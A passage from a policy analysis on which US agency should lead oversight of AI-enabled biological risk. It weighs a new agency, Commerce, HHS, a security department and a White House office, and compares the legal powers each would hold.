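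Limits on the president's power to remove an agency's leaders used to be the strongest protection for its independence, and Snyder and colleagues included one in their design. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) almost certainly makes that limit unenforceable. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that this restriction violated the separation of powers.

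The Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired at will. More than two dozen other agencies run by boards or commissions have similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text and history allow Congress to limit the causes for removal, as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports.

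A biological regulator would write rules, inspect laboratories and punish violations, so it would be in the same position as the FTC. The Court left open whether different principles might apply to the Federal Reserve, which it linked to the first national banks, and to certain specialized courts. A new biosecurity agency could hardly claim either exception. The Texas A&M clause was already doubtful when written, because in 2020 and 2021 the Court had struck down similar protections for agencies with a single director.

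The proposed incident board has a better argument for falling outside the rule, because *Slaughter* left intact the idea that a body exercising no executive power might do so. A board that only collected voluntary reports and published advice might count as such a body. It would lose that argument if Congress also let it compel testimony or impose penalties.

The ruling may also affect the agency's staff. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger called the majority's language on the president's power to remove subordinates "extraordinarily broad" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She noted that the justices stated no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. Inspectors and scientists therefore keep these protections for now, but a later case could weaken them.

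Fixed terms and separate funding remain possible, but neither would stop a determined president from controlling the agency. After *Slaughter*, the president can remove an official before a fixed term ends. Fees could give the agency a steadier income, although universities and small DNA suppliers would object to paying them. The Supreme Court upheld the consumer bureau's unusual funding in 2024, but the following year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Since February 2025, the White House has required independent regulators to submit their major draft rules for its review.

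A new agency could still be separate from the departments that fund and promote research, which was the main reason for proposing one. Congress can create an agency like the EPA, whose head serves at the president's pleasure but does not answer to the HHS or commerce secretary. Kemeny's commission recommended much the same for nuclear safety in 1979, with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Congress could also require the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions, so that a president who fired its head to get a different decision would have to do so publicly.

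Such an agency would still be exposed to political pressure. If its head refused to approve a project that the president favored, the president could replace them with someone more willing, subject to Senate confirmation. But the same is now true of almost any regulator, so although *Slaughter* weakens the case for a new agency, it is not a reason to give the work to a department instead.

### Years of delay

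Critics object that creating an agency would take years, while AI models improve every few months. The NRC and the EPA opened quickly, but only after elected officials had agreed to create them. The NBBA proposal predicts strong political resistance to any new agency. It also acknowledges that moving existing budgets would not be enough, because much of the work falls outside every existing agency's mission. S. 3741, which Congress has not yet passed, calls only for a study of consolidation, in addition to its DNA screening rules.

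Even after enactment, the new agency's rules would take more time. Snyder and colleagues want the agency to review all existing American rules, and those of comparable countries, before it issues its own. Each new rule would then normally need public notice and comment, and companies could challenge it in court.

Supporters can reply that existing rules would stay in force during the transition. Congress routinely provides for this when it moves programs, so laboratories would still have to follow the select agent rules while their inspectors moved to the new agency. Congress could also have Commerce regulate DNA suppliers now and transfer that job later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative supports both a new agency and binding Commerce rules, which suggests that it considers the two compatible.

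Waiting for a better moment is also risky. After a serious accident or attack, Congress might create an agency with little time to decide what belonged in it. It created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A design prepared in advance would be useful even if Congress did not act on it soon.

### Staff and expertise

A transfer can also drive away the people who make a program work. Select agent inspectors at the CDC can consult its virologists, and those at the Agriculture Department know farms and veterinarians. A new agency would have to replace these contacts with formal agreements. It would also have to recruit from a biosafety workforce that Snyder and colleagues report is aging rapidly while demand for it grows.

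The losses depend partly on how Congress manages the move. When the Agriculture Department relocated two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, most of the affected employees declined to go. A biological agency could avoid that mistake by leaving inspectors in their current offices. Under the Texas A&M plan, the NIH and the CDC would also keep writing the main laboratory safety manuals, and the Agriculture Department would keep issuing plant disease permits, which are part of a larger system for plants and pests.

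AI specialists would be harder to hire. CAISI already struggles to match private salaries, and the NSA and the national laboratories want many of the same people. If the new agency built its own model-testing team, it might take staff from CAISI and leave the government with two weak teams. Congress could let the agency pay more than the normal federal scale, as it has for the Securities and Exchange Commission, but even those salaries would be well below what leading AI companies offer.

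A better reply is that the agency would not need many AI engineers if it advised on biology and left testing to CAISSI, as defenders of HHS propose HHS should do. But the agency would then depend on another department, which a single agency was supposed to avoid, and HHS could give the same advice without a new statute.

### Another layer of approval

Researchers and companies fear that a new agency would add to the requirements they already face. Some life scientists told Snyder and colleagues that the current system is good enough, or that any change, even one meant to simplify the rules, would slow research. Several biosafety and biosecurity professionals, however, were enthusiastic.

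Consolidation could reduce the burden on universities with federal grants. Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programs that divide the core work of biological oversight. Under their proposal, other agencies would read the new authority's inspection results before sending their own inspectors, and institutions with good records would get fewer visits. They would also fund research into which precautions prevent accidents, so that the authority could drop useless ones. The existing evidence is thin; a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory infections could not identify the immediate cause in 80 percent of cases.

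These savings would appear only if Congress removed old duties when it created new ones. The NIH could still attach its own safety conditions to grants, and the White House policies of July and November 2026 would remain in effect until a president withdrew or replaced them. A statute that created the agency but left both in place would justify the researchers' fear.

Private companies have a stronger complaint, because many of them now face little federal oversight and would face more. A firm working with dangerous pathogens would have to register, and the public could see most of what it reported about its facilities and agents. Suppliers might have to share records of sales of specialized equipment, such as the suits worn in the highest-security laboratories. Supporters accept these burdens because one of their main aims is to close the gap in oversight of private research. They also argue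 that the most dangerous work is a very small share of biology. Snyder and colleagues estimate that research with potential pandemic pathogens would equal at most 0.1 percent of the NIH's annual awards, based on a deliberately high assumption of 50 new projects a year.

The proposals as written give AI developers little reason to worry, because none would require approval before a model's release. If Congress added an approval requirement, a developer might need to satisfy CAISSI, the NSA and the new agency about the same model. The law could limit this duplication by requiring one set of biological tests and making all three accept the results.

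## The powers a lead would need

A lead in any of these places could do only what statutes and the president's orders allowed. The proposals include nine powers, which differ mainly in how far the lead could act against someone who refuses to cooperate. The first three apply to other agencies and would be enough for a coordinator. The other six apply to companies. A regulator would need most of them, and Congress would have to grant nearly all of those.

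### Powers over other agencies

The weakest power is to convene agencies. It lets a lead find a task that all of them have neglected and assign it to one. The president can grant this power in a short order. Skeptics say that meetings rarely settle anything, and slow progress so far gives them some support. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening synthetic DNA and ten to modernize its policy on research that others could misuse. A convener would be more likely to succeed with permanent staff and direct access to the president. An order can provide both, at least until the next president takes office.

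Obtaining information from agencies takes a little more authority. A lead who knows what CAISI found in a model and what DNA suppliers told the FBI can compare the two. The president can order agencies to share most of what they hold, though some secrecy rules, such as those for grand jury evidence, come from the courts and Congress. Intelligence officers and companies worry that wider sharing will lead to leaks. As a partial solution, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Fusion Cell" inside CAISI, where specialists from Commerce, Energy, Defense, HHS and the intelligence agencies could discuss sensitive findings in one room instead of circulating copies. Under their Harvard plan, Congress would create the cell, but a president could probably start a smaller one by lending staff.

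Budget review lets the lead challenge an agency that neglects its share of the work. The president can order agencies to show their spending plans to the lead before the White House budget office settles them. A lasting power to certify or reject those plans, like the drug policy office's, requires a statute. The president and Congress can still refuse the lead's requests, and each department already has people arguing for its other programs. These checks address departments' complaint that an official with only one subject will always want more money for it.

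### Reports and tests

The mildest power over companies is to require incident reports. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to make AI developers, cloud providers and relevant research institutions report dangerous capabilities, unauthorized access to sensitive models, evidence of malicious use and failed safeguards. A federal office would keep the reports in a secure database and send Congress anonymized lessons. By comparing reports, the office could notice patterns that a single report might not reveal, such as three companies banning the same customer.

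California already has a narrower version. Its 2025 law requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that overriding state laws without a federal replacement would remove the country's only mandatory AI safety duties.

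Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress has kept it in force, gives the president one way to demand information from private companies without a new statute. It allows compulsory surveys, which the Commerce Department's export control agency already runs. A survey must concern American industry's capacity to support national defense and must not duplicate another. It can cover research, customers and business strategy, and a company that refuses to answer faces civil or criminal penalties. The lead could use a survey to learn which developers test their models for biological dangers, but surveys are a slow way to learn about an incident that has just happened.

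The act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent duty. It lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025, and the extension in force when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote ran only to September 30, 2026, so any use of section 705 in December depends on a later renewal. Using the act on chatbots could also be opposed on principle, as another stretch of the law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A defender could answer that asking questions is the act's least intrusive use, and that biological weapons are closer to national defense than the heat pumps for which President Biden invoked it in 2022.

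Any reporting duty could backfire, because a company that must disclose what it finds has less reason to look. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to test as well as report.

Testing before release would show the lead what a model can do while the developer can still fix it. Today this testing requires the developer's consent. A president could put more pressure on developers by making tests a condition of federal contracts, cloud credits and research partnerships. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say this step needs no new authority. A company that wanted none of these benefits could still refuse, so requiring every developer to allow testing would take an act of Congress.

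The Harvard plan would also test smaller models trained on biological data, which thresholds based on computing power usually miss. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 biological models by the research group Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications described any safeguards. Testing such models only as the developer built them may not be enough. The makers of Evo 1, an openly published DNA model, left some virus data out of its training as a precaution, but other researchers later restored much of the missing ability by retraining it.

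Developers fear that an understaffed government office would delay their products. Congress could set a time limit for the tests and let the office hire outside the normal federal rules and pay scales. But a rushed test might miss a danger and still reassure buyers, so the office would need enough testers to meet the limit.

### Rules, audits, halts and penalties

In a second Harvard report, the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists what the federal government lacks for frontier models:

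- a single regulator for AI and biosecurity;
- authority to license frontier models;
- mandatory review before release;
- mandatory audits by outsiders;
- a federal minimum standard for incident reporting; and
- a clear power to stop a release.

Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for these powers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a comparable model without equivalent protections. The Belfer Center also finds gaps in DNA screening and in outbreak detection, where no federal rule requires a response to a warning sign.

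Binding rules would fill several of these gaps at once by setting requirements for every developer or DNA supplier. According to the Belfer Center, agencies can regulate parts of frontier AI under the Defense Production Act, export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but comprehensive oversight would require legislation. Critics of regulation expect rules to go out of date quickly and put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. A statute could keep the rules current by setting the required outcome, such as a model that resists attempts to get dangerous help from it, and letting the lead revise the technical tests. The competitive disadvantage is harder to address because a foreign developer with no American business can ignore the rules.

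Audits let the lead check whether companies follow the rules. A president can require audits of grant recipients, but Congress would have to authorize them for everyone else. Even then, under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses entry, unless it belongs to a closely regulated industry.

The government may not have enough experts to do the audits itself. The Belfer Center therefore proposes that it license private auditors, who would enforce government-defined safety outcomes using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. Developers might hire the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, the lead could assign auditors to companies, repeat some audits itself and withdraw licenses from firms that missed serious problems. The lead would still need its own specialists to judge the quality of the audits.

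The power to stop a release or shipment matters most when a danger is close. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so a halt has to come before publication. No statute clearly lets any agency stop a model's release because of biological risk. Select agent rules require approval before a laboratory transfers a listed agent, but most suspicious DNA would fall outside that list.

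The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows what can go wrong when officials improvise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company, who claimed that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier notice of a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said instead that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, who refused, to fix the problem or remove the model. Because there was no required procedure, outsiders could not easily tell which account was right.

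Developers have good reason to fear a mistaken halt. Congress could limit the harm by copying the Food and Drug Administration's rules for halting drug trials. The agency can put a trial on hold by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. A hold on an AI model could expire automatically unless the lead justified it to a court. Courts might still object if the hold stopped someone from publishing a model. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights.

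Penalties come last because they take money, or even liberty, from someone who broke the rules. Only Congress can create new ones, although a president can threaten to withhold grants. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the lead to impose civil fines and refer some cases to the Federal Trade Commission. Imposing fines may have become harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had to give people accused of fraud a jury trial before fining them. A biological regulator might also have to go to court. Harsh penalties can also discourage honest reporting, so Congress could punish concealment more severely than a promptly reported mistake.

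### What the Federation of American Scientists would require

The Federation of American Scientists argues that each agency sees only the problems its existing tools can address, like someone searching only under a streetlight. A researcher whose organism is not a select agent may therefore conclude that its security is not a concern. After something goes wrong, the government picks the most readily available tool and gives the job to whichever agency can most conveniently use it.

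The June order fits this argument. Officials worried that any user might exploit a way around a model's safeguards, but their tool was an export control, so they banned access by foreigners. The July research policy is evidence that agencies can sometimes do better. According to an HHS summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire, the policy is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. But the government still enforces it through research grants, a familiar tool.

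The Federation of American Scientists sets seven requirements for any new institution. Some would need legal powers, while others depend more on skilled staff and good habits.

| Requirement | What it would take |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify a concern before choosing a tool, and keep the two decisions separate | Mostly competence: analysts whose jobs do not depend on one program |
| 2. Draw on several sectors, judge by risk, and keep any one sector from dominating | Mostly competence, with rules against conflicts of interest |
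| 3. Cover the whole path from early research to use, whoever pays for it | Legal power over private laboratories, suppliers and developers |
| 4. Create new methods of oversight when the old ones fail | Both: inventing a method takes skill, and making it binding takes a statute |
| 5. Test those methods before using them everywhere | Both: a statute to protect companies that take part, and people who can run a fair trial |
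| 6. See each solution through until agencies use it | Authority over agencies, which an order can give, and staff who stay long enough |
| 7. Update oversight regularly, as engineers update software | Mostly competence, plus a legal procedure for quick revisions |

Requirement 3 most clearly needs Congress, and it would close the widest gap in the present system. A president could start on the others without waiting for Congress. For example, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's brief for the Atlantic Council calls for investment in model evaluation, better DNA screening and methods for tracing an outbreak's source. Agencies could pay for much of that under existing law if they had the money.

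The Federation of American Scientists believes an agency built on these requirements would have had DNA screening in place within 18 months instead of two decades, and a no-fault system for reporting suspicious orders within two years. Those figures are guesses about a hypothetical agency, and they assume Congress would have given it power over private suppliers from the start. The federation leaves the question of where to put the agency to political negotiation.

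### Triggers and actions agreed in advance

Raj Panjabi, who ran biosecurity at the White House under President Biden and now serves on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, wants officials to decide before a crisis when a lead should use its powers. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a 2023 alert that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

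Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI, with an observable trigger for each action. He says AI crossed a biological threshold in 2026 and no action followed because nobody had decided what to do if that happened. He proposes three pairs of triggers and actions.

| Trigger | Action | Authority it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators attack models before release to find dangerous capabilities | Congress, to compel every developer; contract conditions would reach some |
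| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Design tools carry watermarks and tracing features | Grant conditions for federally funded toolmakers; Congress for private ones |
| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers | Congress, for private buyers and the suppliers that serve only them |

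The comparison with bird flu is weaker than it looks. The White House could brief the president and ask for vaccine money as soon as the virus began spreading between people, but no official could order most of these AI measures the day after a trigger, and writing the rules could take a year or more. In the second pair, toolmakers would also need to add watermarks before anyone could reliably detect the trigger, because without a watermark a supplier may be unable to tell that AI produced a sequence.

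Congress could avoid the delay by passing the rules now and having them take effect when a named official finds that a trigger has occurred. It has long written laws this way, and the Supreme Court upheld one on tariffs in 1892. The statute would need a more exact test than "greatly reduced". The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not have met the first or third trigger. If a new trial gave a borderline result, the choice of official could matter as much as the statute's wording.

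The U.S. response to COVID-19 shows why a trigger needs to be tied to an action. The government declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, when it had detected seven cases. The president proclaimed a national emergency on March 13, after the count had passed 1,600. Between the two declarations, about eight million people arrived from overseas, according to the Belfer Center. The January declaration did not set off enough testing or other measures to contain the virus.

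### One week under present law

Suppose that on a Monday in December 2026 a developer finds that its unreleased model has crossed the company's own threshold for giving dangerous help with biology. That Thursday, a DNA supplier flags an order from a small private company that takes no federal money. The sequence is on no official list, but the supplier's software predicts a worrying function, and the customer's explanation doesn't check out. Nobody knows whether the customer has used the developer's earlier models.

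No federal law requires the developer to tell anyone. California's law probably doesn't require an immediate report either, since its definition of a critical incident mainly covers actual harm, stolen models and loss of control. The developer would probably still tell CAISI under their testing agreement. It might also tell the White House, which OpenAI briefed on biological threats earlier in the year, according to UNN. The Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate reports of incidents, but apparently cannot punish a company that doesn't report them.

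The DNA supplier would probably call the FBI. Federal guidance has long advised this, and the November policy requires it of approved screening services as its requirements phase in. The FBI would then know about the order and CAISI would know about the model, but no rule requires either to tell the other. The small White House staff might connect the two reports if it received both.

The FBI has the best chance of getting records. If agents suspect a crime, prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to obtain the supplier's files. Agents would generally need a warrant to search the customer's laboratory or read the customer's conversations with a chatbot. A strange order and a poor explanation might not be enough for a judge to grant one. CAISI cannot demand anything, and the CDC cannot inspect a laboratory just because someone there ordered an unlisted sequence.

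If the developer agrees, CAISI can test the model with help from biologists at other agencies. The FBI can ask government virologists what the DNA sequence might do. The two groups may never share their findings, even though the most useful question is whether the model, or an earlier version, could have designed a similar sequence.

The developer can delay its own release. If it refused, the Commerce Department could try an export control letter like the one it sent in June, but a court might reject it. The supplier can decline the order, and the FBI can seize the DNA with a warrant if the DNA is evidence of a crime. Otherwise the customer can try another supplier or divide the order among several. The Belfer Center recommends a central screening system to detect divided orders, which no single supplier can see.

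Each organization would pay for its own part. The developer would lose sales while it waited, the supplier would lose the order, and CAISI would have to fund its testing of the model from a small budget. If the DNA later caused an outbreak, victims could sue, but they would struggle to prove which company's carelessness had harmed them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think existing liability law is too weak to handle the risk alone. They discuss a stricter rule based on the old law of wild animals, which makes owners pay for any harm their animals cause, however careful the owners were.

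### The same week under each placement

If Congress kept responsibility divided but enacted the Harvard plan, the developer would have to report to CAISI on Monday. CAISI could test the model and fine the company for breaking the rules, though developers might then be less open with its testers. The supplier would have to screen the order, but Congress would still have to choose who would enforce that requirement. CAISI and the FBI could compare the two cases in the fusion cell. The plan would pay for some incentives through tax credits, so taxpayers would share the companies' costs.

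A White House lead would probably hear about both events by Thursday night. The lead could have CAISI, the FBI, HHS and the intelligence agencies working together the next morning, and could press the budget office to find money. This is the largest improvement a president could make without Congress. But the lead would have no power over the developer, the supplier or the customer. To get records or stop a shipment, the lead would need to rely on another agency's powers, and the same parties would bear the costs as now.

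If the lead were at Commerce and S. 3741 were in force, the same department would handle both the model and the suspicious order. Commerce could check whether the supplier had followed the rules and look for related orders elsewhere, while CAISI tested the model with the developer's consent. If the supplier had broken the rules, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to stop. Commerce would still need the FBI to investigate the customer and HHS to prepare for an outbreak. Suppliers would pay for screening and probably pass the cost on to customers.

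An HHS lead would be quickest to judge what the sequence might do to people. ASPR could begin planning treatments, and the CDC could check whether existing tests would detect the agent. HHS might also quickly add the agent to the select agent list. Later transfers would then need approval, though the listing might not cover every DNA fragment. HHS could not demand the model or delay its release. It would have to pay for any new treatment, possibly with money from other health programs.

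A security lead would help most by finding out who the customer was. Intelligence officers could check foreign connections, and FBI agents could start interviews. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could also insist on testing the model, but it couldn't block the release if the developer cooperated. The supplier might never learn whether its warning was right, because the answer could be secret. Taxpayers would pay for the tests, and the developer would pay for its own staff's time on them.

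A new agency based on the Texas A&M plan would regulate the supplier directly and could demand its records. It could also visit the customer and forbid the riskiest kind of experiment until a panel approved it. No other placement would give the lead as much control over the customer's laboratory. The agency would have much less control over the model, because it would depend on CAISI for the results and could not delay the release. Congress might fund the agency through appropriations or through fees on laboratories and suppliers.

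### Powers and placements compared

The first two powers, and a weak form of the third, are the only ones a president can give by order to a lead placed anywhere in government. Commerce and HHS already have some of the stronger powers, but Commerce's cover exports and HHS's cover listed pathogens. No placement has a secure power to stop an AI model because of biological risk.

| Power | Divided, as in December 2026 | White House | Commerce | HHS | Security department | New agency |
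|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene agencies | OSTP, for particular policies | Yes, by order | If the president orders it | For health emergencies; otherwise by order | If the president orders it | Yes, if its statute says so |
| Obtain information from agencies | Each keeps its own | Yes, by order | By order | By order | By order, with the best access to secrets | By order or statute |
| Review other agencies' budgets | Budget office only | By order; certification needs a statute | By order, with little influence | By order, with little influence | By order; the intelligence director already reviews intelligence budgets | By order; certification needs a statute |
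| Require incident reports | State laws on AI; federal rules on listed pathogens | No | Surveys, if the Defense Production Act is in force | For listed pathogens only | Needs a statute | Laboratories and suppliers, by statute |
| Test models before release | CAISI, if developers agree | No | CAISI, if developers agree | Can advise on biology | Compulsory at Energy under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not in current proposals |
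| Set binding rules | Listed pathogens and exports | No | Exports now; DNA suppliers under S. 3741 | Listed pathogens now | Needs a statute | Laboratories and suppliers, by statute |
| Audit | Pathogen laboratories and grant recipients | No | DNA suppliers under S. 3741 | Pathogen laboratories and grant recipients | AI developers under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Laboratories and suppliers, by statute |
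| Stop a release or shipment | Listed pathogens and exports; untested for biological risk from models | Only through another agency | Exports now, with doubtful power over models; unscreened DNA through the courts under S. 3741 | Transfers of listed pathogens | Models whose developers refuse testing, under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Unapproved high-risk research, by statute |
| Impose penalties | Under existing statutes | No | Exports now; DNA suppliers through the courts under S. 3741 | Violations involving listed pathogens | At least $1 million a day under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | By statute, perhaps through the courts |

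## Where the positions part, and why no agreement has formed

Only Congress could grant most of the stronger powers, and it would have to name an agency to hold them. Many of the groups urging Congress to act agree that responsibility for biological risk is too scattered, but they either leave the choice of agency open or name different agencies.

### Agreement on the need for a lead

In one paper, the Federation of American Scientists deliberately leaves the location to political negotiation because it thinks any institution that met all seven of its requirements could work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, another federation publication, instead proposes developing Commerce's CAISI into a "CAISI+" that would lead national AI safety work and coordinate crisis response. The first paper starts from biology and the second from advanced AI, which may explain why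 only the second names an AI-testing center.

NTI asks Congress for a new, independent agency covering human, animal and plant health. Only for biosecurity reviews of federally funded research does it ask Congress to "designate or create" a lead agency to set best practices, which means an existing agency could oversee those reviews. NTI would also give CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, at least $8 million a year for work on AI and biology, so the new agency would share that subject with Commerce.

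Section 6 of S. 3741, the U.S. Senate bill on DNA screening, would refer the question to OSTP. Within 90 days of enactment, OSTP would have to list all federal biosafety and biosecurity powers, judge whether agencies use them well, and write a plan for better oversight. It would then have up to 90 more days to tell Congress which powers belong together and whether that requires a new government body. Congress could therefore wait about six months for a recommendation, which it would not have to act on.

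The review would also come early, since it has to consider how to consolidate Commerce's new DNA rules with other powers, but Commerce would have a year to write those rules. OSTP has a stake in the outcome because it leads the current policies on DNA screening and high-risk research, both of which it finished late. Evans and colleagues still welcomed the review as a practical first step.

The campaign group ControlAI prefers an AI regulator led by commissioners from both parties, with staggered terms. But it accepts that Congress might keep the testing body in Commerce, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or create a committee of agencies. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the staggered terms would offer little protection.

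### The 2024 framework and the bill that followed

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, to keep them from contributing to biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. Developers would notify the overseer before training such a model and obtain a license before releasing it. Their proposal, archived in AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists four possible overseers.

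| Possible overseer | Reason the senators gave |
|---|---|
| A new interagency body, modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies (CFIUS) | It could use each agency's specialists and keep the agencies in contact |
| Department of Commerce | It could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Department of Energy | It has expertise in supercomputing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long handled classified and restricted information |
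| A new agency | The risks are new and do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction |

The senators' options for placing the overseer did not include HHS, Homeland Security or a White House office. They gave a reason for each option but did not compare the drawbacks. They were firmer that the overseer, wherever it was placed, would need AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, who could come on loan from other agencies. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* invited comments until May 17.

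MeriTalk reports that the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, filed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on December 19. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary who would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards. It included a presumption of approval, which the framework had not. Developers who broke the law would have faced penalties.

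Senator Maggie Hassan's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, gives no reason for choosing Commerce over the other three options. Moran said the group had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others. Companies may have found Commerce the least threatening choice, but none of the senators said so. The bill kept part of the interagency idea by describing its reviews as similar to those of CFIUS. It lapsed about two weeks after the announcement, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

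### What practitioners agreed on

Two meetings of specialists made no progress on where to place the lead role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 50 experts in June 2025. They favored several layers of defense, from safeguards on AI models to outbreak preparedness, because any single layer could fail. Several blamed slow progress on scattered responsibility and a shortage of champions. One of the report's policy options is for the executive branch to consolidate and coordinate responsibilities for AI and biology. The option does not specify an office, and the participants did not endorse the report's options.

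In a background paper for the roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked who should regulate an AI that can design DNA, and whether to treat it as a munition, a software product or a public health issue. Each classification would give the job to a different department, which helps explain why agreement has been difficult.

*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department national laboratory. Participants agreed that public health and national security agencies need to work together but thought that fully integrating them would probably do harm. Health agencies depend on public trust and routine services, while security agencies concentrate on adversaries. Participants also broadly agreed that security institutions should not take over public health. This counts against putting a security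 department in charge of everything from AI models to outbreak response.

Many at the workshop thought the government already had adequate plans but had failed to carry them out. They concluded that aligning health with security required sustained investment, clearer messages and better coordination, not a redesign of institutions. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, calls the country's biosecurity problem structural and warns that partial fixes only create an illusion of progress.

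The two views mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Agencies preparing for an outbreak already have many of the powers they need, so money and follow-through could help a great deal. But better follow-through would not give the government the power it lacks over private DNA suppliers.

The workshop left open how far to integrate health and security, whether existing institutions could support closer coordination, and how to maintain funding and attention between crises. Participants also stressed the importance of government-led testing of frontier models, but the summary does not specify which agency should do it.

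### Knowledge of AI, biology or adversaries

People who disagree about where to place the lead often disagree about which kind of knowledge the government will find hardest to obtain. Supporters of Commerce think it is knowledge of AI, supporters of HHS think it is knowledge of biology, and supporters of a security department think it is knowledge of who might attack.

There is evidence for each view. CAISI struggles to match private salaries, and government knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. One participant in the federation's roundtable noted that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. HHS lost many disease specialists in 2025. A model's plausible answer may still fail in a laboratory for reasons that only an experienced biologist would recognize.

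The evidence on adversaries is more mixed. According to Buchanan and colleagues, participants could not say whether foreign governments' intentions were "secrets or mysteries." Intelligence agencies might uncover a secret, but they would have less advantage if foreign leaders had not decided what to do. Participants also thought almost no terrorist groups intended to use biological weapons, because such groups usually want attacks that are dramatic and easy to attribute.

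The workshop raised a fourth kind of knowledge that most proposals neglect, which is knowledge of threats to agriculture. Participants generally agreed that state weapons programs had traditionally threatened crops and livestock most. Neither CAISI's engineers nor HHS's physicians are the obvious people to assess that danger. This supports NTI's proposal to cover animals and plants as well as people, or at least a formal role for the Agriculture Department.

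A controlled comparison could reduce this disagreement. CAISI could give the same biological test results to separate teams of AI engineers, biologists and analysts with access to intelligence, and record how often each team's knowledge changed the final judgment. If intelligence rarely mattered, those who want a security department to lead should accept an advisory role for it. If intelligence often made a reassuring result alarming, Commerce's supporters should doubt that CAISI could lead without it. The same test would show whether biologists at HHS needed a larger role than commenting.

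### Access to the president

Supporters of a White House office accept some instability in exchange for authority over many departments. The workshop's participants discussed this in connection with biosurveillance, the collection of early signs of an outbreak, rather than AI. They wanted one federal office to combine agencies' data and suggested placing it in the White House, modeled on the Office of the National Cyber Director. Most wanted it to have budget authority, but others warned that centralizing the money would not settle the competition between deliberate and natural threats and might weaken biodefense.

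Buchanan and colleagues reasoned partly that interest in Congress will continue to rise and fall. But they also describe White House interest in biosecurity rising and falling for nearly 30 years, across six administrations. Their model has also become less reassuring since the cyber director was removed in November 2026, and the pandemic office had already emptied in 2025.

These changes also affected Homeland Security's weapons office and the intelligence director's biosecurity center. So a fair comparison is between White House offices and small units inside departments, not whole departments.

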